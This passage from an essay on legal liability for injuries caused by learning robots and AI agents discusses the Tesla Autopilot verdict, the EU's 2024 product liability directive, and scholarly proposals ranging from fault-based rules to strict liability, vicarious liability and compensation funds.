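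Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause and that the company had no duty to warn. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation, the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *Model S on Autopilot Kills a Bystander* (2026).

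If the verdict stands, it will be good evidence that a claimant can prove an AI product defective without explaining its internal failure. It will be much weaker evidence about fully autonomous robots, because Autopilot required a driver to supervise it constantly. Tesla should have foreseen largely human behaviour, since people stop paying attention when a car seems to drive itself. Casey had already described earlier Tesla crashes as "driverless" only in the narrowest sense. If nobody supervises a robot, the manufacturer cannot shift two-thirds of the blame to a driver, but the claimant also cannot use the argument that worked best here, that the manufacturer should have foreseen the driver's inattention.

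### The new European rules

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The update, Directive 2024/2853, covers software and directly addresses several parts of the learning objection.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the opposite of the conclusion Karnow feared about the arm's habit.

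The directive also changes the period for which courts assess a product's safety. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by updating its software, that period runs until the control ends. The manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide a safety update. Januschewsky (2026), writing as someone about to release his own app, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the change matters more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software.

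A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible may ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

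Another presumption may matter most for neural networks. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. In Bathaee's analysis, opacity defeats the injured person's claim, but this rule moves much of the burden to the manufacturer, which may have to defend a network it cannot explain either.

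Foreseeability still matters in one defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product, although member states have some room to exclude this defence. The standard is what science could have discovered, which is stricter than what the company knew. A learned behaviour that no existing test could reveal might still qualify for the defence, and courts will have to reconcile that with the preamble.

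The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national laws. A robot arm sold in November 2026 generally stays under the old rules even if it injures somebody in 2030. Not every country is ready. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's draft law, which was out for consultation until 12 November, had still not reached parliament as a government bill. The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until the state has passed a law to implement it.

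The directive leaves other gaps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. The directive is also aimed at those who make and supply products, so the delivery worker would have to rely on national law for a claim against a warehouse that merely ran the arm. The European Commission has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

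### AI agents and the limits of tracing

The newest scholarship is about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Abungu (2026) observes that the unpredictability that lets autonomous systems find novel solutions may also lead them to cause harm in ways "no human explicitly foresaw". But negligence has never required explicit foresight. A company that sells a robot for its ability to find solutions its engineers would have missed should expect some of those solutions to be bad, and can reasonably be asked to limit what the robot may try.

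Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, go much further. They describe agents whose behaviour is partly random, changes as users interact with them and adapts to new contexts. Nobody can then reliably separate the human contributions from the machine's. In such cases, Mukherjee and Chang want tort law to use strict or no-fault schemes, organized by enterprise or by sector, instead of tracing causes.

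Mukherjee and Chang's leading example is a research agent that helps someone write a report, where it may be impossible to say whose idea a paragraph was. In the warehouse case, by contrast, the worker whose hand was crushed contributed nothing to the arm's training, and everyone knows which machine closed on her. The uncertainty is over which company should have prevented the injury, and settings, test results and logs can often resolve it. Mukherjee and Chang themselves would stop tracing only where the origin cannot be determined despite reasonable efforts to record it. For the warehouse arm, that leaves cases where good records still don't reveal anyone's mistake. A harder case for Barfield is an arm that hurts the worker despite a sensible force limit, thorough tests and a complete log.

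## Who should pay when no fault or defect can be shown

When everyone who built and ran a robot was careful and nobody can find a defect, negligence and strict product liability leave the injured person to bear the loss. Barfield ends his 2018 article by discussing different approaches to allocating liability. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite him for two points that describe a gap in the law but don't settle who should fill it. The first is that the American precedents on robots predate machine learning and concern machines that were not autonomous, and the second is that some systems may cause kinds of harm that nobody could foresee.

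His 2021 article is just as descriptive on this question. He observes that automatic feedback makes it hard to hold a human operator liable. Other writers have proposed making companies liable for robots as they are for employees, or making manufacturers pay for every accident, but Barfield proposes neither.

Suppose a grocer runs a delivery robot that travels along the pavement at walking pace and learned to steer from practice. One morning it turns to avoid a parked bicycle, hits a woman standing at a bus stop and breaks her ankle, which costs her $50,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The manufacturer had tested the robot thoroughly, and the grocer had maintained it and chosen a sensible route. No expert can explain the turn or identify a safer design at a reasonable cost, and the court declines to infer a defect from the accident alone.

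### Keeping fault as the test

Under current American law, neither company owes her anything. Hubbard, in *Sophisticated Robots* (2015), defends the rules behind that outcome as a fair balance between safety and innovation. A manufacturer pays if it passed up a safer design that would have cost less than the injuries it prevented. If every safer design would have cost more, the victim goes uncompensated. Lifts, escalators and surgical robots developed under these rules despite lawsuits, so Hubbard sees little evidence that the law needs fundamental change. He also argues that a self-driving system that is safer overall than a human driver can still be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

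Hubbard accepts that some victims may end up worse off. Jurors can usually recognize careless driving without help, but a product liability claim needs expert witnesses, so lawyers bring one only when the damages are high. As machines replace drivers, people with smaller injuries may be unable to bring claims they would once have won, even when the machine is defective. He argues that fault-based law has always left some claims too expensive to bring. That is true, but it weakens his case for the balance, because a manufacturer that nobody can afford to sue does not face the costs meant to make it careful.

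Rachum-Twaig would keep liability based on fault but define in advance some of the care required. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, he proposes that companies have duties to monitor the robot, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it after the sale. A company that neglected any of these duties would be presumed negligent. If it met them all, ordinary tort law would decide the case.

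This would help many people for whom proving a case is expensive. If the manufacturer had never fitted an emergency brake, the woman could point to its absence without paying anyone to examine the neural network. But if the companies did everything on the list, as the careful ones in this example presumably did, the rules that gave her nothing would apply again. The list could also go out of date, and a company that has met it has little legal reason to do more until a court or legislature adds to it.

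### Treating the robot as an employee

If a human courier had carelessly pushed a trolley into her, the grocer would have had to pay, even if it had trained him well. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would extend this employer's liability to AI. Lior thinks AI is better compared to an agent than to a product, an animal, an electronic person or a slave, and argues that the resulting strict liability would give the industry a rule to rely on and victims a remedy.

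Who pays depends largely on what the robot is compared to. Parents are generally liable only for their own carelessness in supervising a child, as Hubbard notes, while the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. It is not obvious that a robot is more like a child than a wild animal.

The comparison with employees is also difficult because an employer is liable under that rule only if the employee committed a wrong. Unless another requirement replaces that one for robots, the grocer would have to pay for every accident its robot causes, which it doesn't have to do for its human couriers.

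In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Pinchas Huberman proposes that courts judge a machine's outward conduct by the standard of a reasonable person in the same circumstances, so nobody has to inspect the algorithm. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and injures a pedestrian, it has acted negligently only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. If the machine was negligent, the company that deployed it would be liable, provided the accident was a characteristic risk of the job the machine was doing.

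Barfield borrows a crane example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. If a human operator misjudges the drop point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by, courts ask whether the operator was negligent. If the crane itself tips over, they ask whether it was defective. When a computer operates the crane and misjudges the drop point, current law treats the accident like the tipping crane, although it looks much more like the operator's mistake.

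Huberman argues that a machine can be treated as negligent even though it has no mind, because negligence law does not judge people's minds either. A driver who does his honest best is still liable if he drives worse than a reasonable person. Huberman agrees that calling the machine an actor is a legal fiction, but the fiction departs less from existing negligence law than it might seem, and the machine needs no rights or duties of its own. Huberman calls it a "pure legal agent", one that can make its deployer liable but can never be liable itself.

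The woman at the bus stop would win under this test, because a careful courier would have waited or gone round the other side. If she had instead slipped on ice and fallen in front of the robot too late for anyone to stop, a careful courier would have hit her too, so the robot would have committed no wrong and she would bear her own loss. Huberman accepts this result. Making deployers pay for every harm would be absolute liability, which he considers foreign to tort law.

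His standard would excuse robots that fail to use abilities people lack. A robot with cameras on all sides may be able to see a child running up behind it, which a courier pushing a trolley could not. If the robot does not react to the child, it still passes the reasonable-person test. Courts could instead ask what a reasonable robot would have done, but then they would need experts again. Like Casey's approach, the test also works best for jobs that jurors understand.

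### Whether autonomy breaks the analogy

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck accepts that today's machines are agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them. His HAL example is about fully autonomous machines, which may not be anyone's agents or instruments.

Huberman replies that employers are already liable for acts they never authorized, and even for some they had forbidden. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock. The government had to pay because drunken sailors crossing the dock were a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. By the same reasoning, a collision on the pavement is a characteristic risk of delivering groceries by robot, even if nobody could have predicted the particular turn. Huberman allows some exceptions. If a car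 starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide, the death may be outside the risks of driving.

This seems a good answer for robots with a definite job. It is less useful for a general-purpose household robot, because almost anything the robot does might count as part of its work.

Hubbard objects on different grounds, arguing that the reasons for holding employers liable are specific to human employees. One reason is that a corporation can act only through people, so without vicarious liability it would escape liability altogether. He doubts that the doctrine fits a robot unless its abilities approach a human's, in which case the law would also have to decide whether anyone could own it. But he also justifies the doctrine on the ground that an employer should answer for wrongs committed in work from which it benefits. That reason applies to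 the grocer whether a courier or a robot carries the bags.

Huberman does not settle who the deployer is, and leaves the choice between users and distributors to policy. The grocer uses the robot, but the manufacturer trained it to steer as it does. Legislation could make the choice in advance. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, recommends defining roles like the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which designates who is responsible for a vehicle. If a public register named one company as responsible for a delivery robot, the injured woman would not face a dispute between the grocer and the manufacturer over which of them is liable.

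### Making the manufacturer or the industry pay

According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, Vladeck proposes that courts infer liability from the accident itself when nobody can establish fault, which amounts to insurance run by judges. He hopes this would protect blameless people, spread the cost more fairly and make it predictable for companies.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi combine fault with strict liability. In *Liability for Robots I* they survey the legal problems and introduce a companion paper with a formal economic model of the incentives. Negligence rules apply to the robot's operator and the potential victim, so both have a reason to be careful. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays. Both the woman at the bus stop and the woman who slipped on the ice would recover from the manufacturer.

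The rule makes the party that can redesign the robot pay the remaining cost. Parisi, in *Liability for Robots*, describes it as a way to make manufacturers improve safety, since they bear the expected cost of accidents that happen without negligence. He assumes, however, that a human operator partly controls the robot. The less the operator does, the less the negligence rule can influence, and with a fully autonomous robot the scheme comes close to ordinary strict liability for the manufacturer.

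Hubbard asks which accidents such a rule would cover. From the 1960s, American courts made sellers strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, without a clear test of what that meant, and later went back to weighing costs and benefits. He fears that the new rule would be just as vague, or else would impose liability for every accident involving a driverless car, which could severely hinder innovation. Guerra, Parisi and Pi can partly answer him, because their negligence rules exclude accidents that a careless operator or victim caused. A court would still have to decide whether the robot caused the injury. If a cyclist runs into a robot waiting at a kerb, it is not obvious that its manufacturer should pay.

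Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose using strict liability when fault cannot be shown, because they consider it punitive and inconsistent. They would set up guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money, and people could claim when a lawsuit was hopeless or too expensive. Hubbard says that no-fault proposals tend to leave open which injuries qualify, whether to pay for pain and suffering, and how the payments fit with other benefits. If a legislature wants to compensate people regardless of fault, he prefers insurance held by the potential victims, because it is cheaper to run and requires no test of wrongdoing.

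Legal personhood would let the woman sue the robot. As the law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *You Can't Sue a Robot*, a robot has no assets, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing. Vladeck's version therefore includes compulsory insurance. For hard cases, Sheriff (2024), in *Defining Autonomy in the Context of Tort Liability*, recommends a variation on Ugo Pagallo's "digital peculium", which is named after the fund a Roman master let a slave manage. In either version, a person or company has to provide the money. Compulsory insurance could pay the woman without making the robot a person, and personhood could leave her worse off if it limited her claim to a fund that was too small.

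### Who pays for the broken ankle

| Rule | The robot turns into her | She slips into its path | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law, which Hubbard defends | She bears the loss | She bears the loss | Take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent |
| Safety duties (Rachum-Twaig) | She bears the loss if the companies met the duties | The same | Monitor, fit a brake and keep patching |
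| Liability for a machine's wrong (Huberman) | The deployer | She bears the loss | Use robots that behave at least as well as a careful person |
| Strict liability by analogy with employers (Lior) | Whoever counts as the robot's employer | Probably the same party | Use safer robots, and fewer of them |
| Court-run insurance (Vladeck) | The robot's insurer, if insurance is compulsory | Probably the same | Reduce premiums, if insurers charge less for safer models |
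| Negligence plus manufacturer liability (Guerra, Parisi and Pi) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Operate carefully and invest in safer designs |
| Guarantee scheme (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | The fund | Probably the fund | Weak, unless riskier companies pay more into it |

### Risk, insurance and blame

Strict liability encourages everyday precautions less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose the manufacturer's robots cause ten accidents a year at $50,000 each. A better sensor would halve the accidents but cost $600,000 a year. Because it would prevent only $250,000 in losses, the manufacturer would not be negligent for leaving it out, and would still leave it out if it had to pay for every accident.

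Under strict liability, accidents add 50 cents to the cost of each delivery, which discourages deliveries that are not worth the risk. The manufacturer would also gain up to $250,000 a year by inventing a cheaper way to halve the accidents, while under a negligence rule it could wait for somebody else to invent one. This is the best argument for Guerra, Parisi and Pi's rule, but the grocer also controls some of the risk, because it decides how many trips to make and whether to send robots past a school at closing time. If the grocer bought the robots at a fixed price, the manufacturer's liability would give it no reason to cut back on trips.

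Strict liability that applies only to robots can also make the safer delivery method cost more in damages. Suppose human couriers would injure 30 people over the same million trips, but only eight of them through carelessness. Their employer would pay $400,000 for those eight injuries, while the company responsible for the robots would pay $500,000 for ten accidents. Huberman's rule avoids this problem by judging the courier and the robot the same way.

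Almost any company can insure against a broken ankle more easily than the woman can absorb the loss. That is a good reason to move the loss off her, but it does little to show which company should bear it. The manufacturer has accident data from every fleet, and the grocer may already have a liability policy, although, as in Shaik's case, it may not cover a robot's own decisions. Moving the cost to manufacturers would not necessarily reduce demand. Hubbard expects higher prices for self-driving cars to come with lower insurance premiums for their owners. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

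The disagreement about blame is harder to settle with numbers. Huberman and Hubbard both think that tort law exists to put right a wrong between two parties. Huberman argues that without a wrong, it is unfair to pick out one defendant when everyone who benefits from the activity could share the loss. Tilley argues in *Just Strict Liability* that the decision to use the machine is itself a wrong, because giving work that calls for human care to something that cannot care treats other people as unworthy of that care, even when the machine is efficient and low-risk. This would give the woman a claim even if nobody had been careless, but it is hard to see how the grocer wronged her by replacing a courier who was more likely to hurt her.

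Judges may be reluctant to go as far as Tilley. *Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts many of the arguments that strict liability is the best approach, but suggests that courts might prefer fault-based rules. A judge could adopt Huberman's test by extending a doctrine that courts already use, whereas a guarantee fund or compulsory insurance would need legislation.
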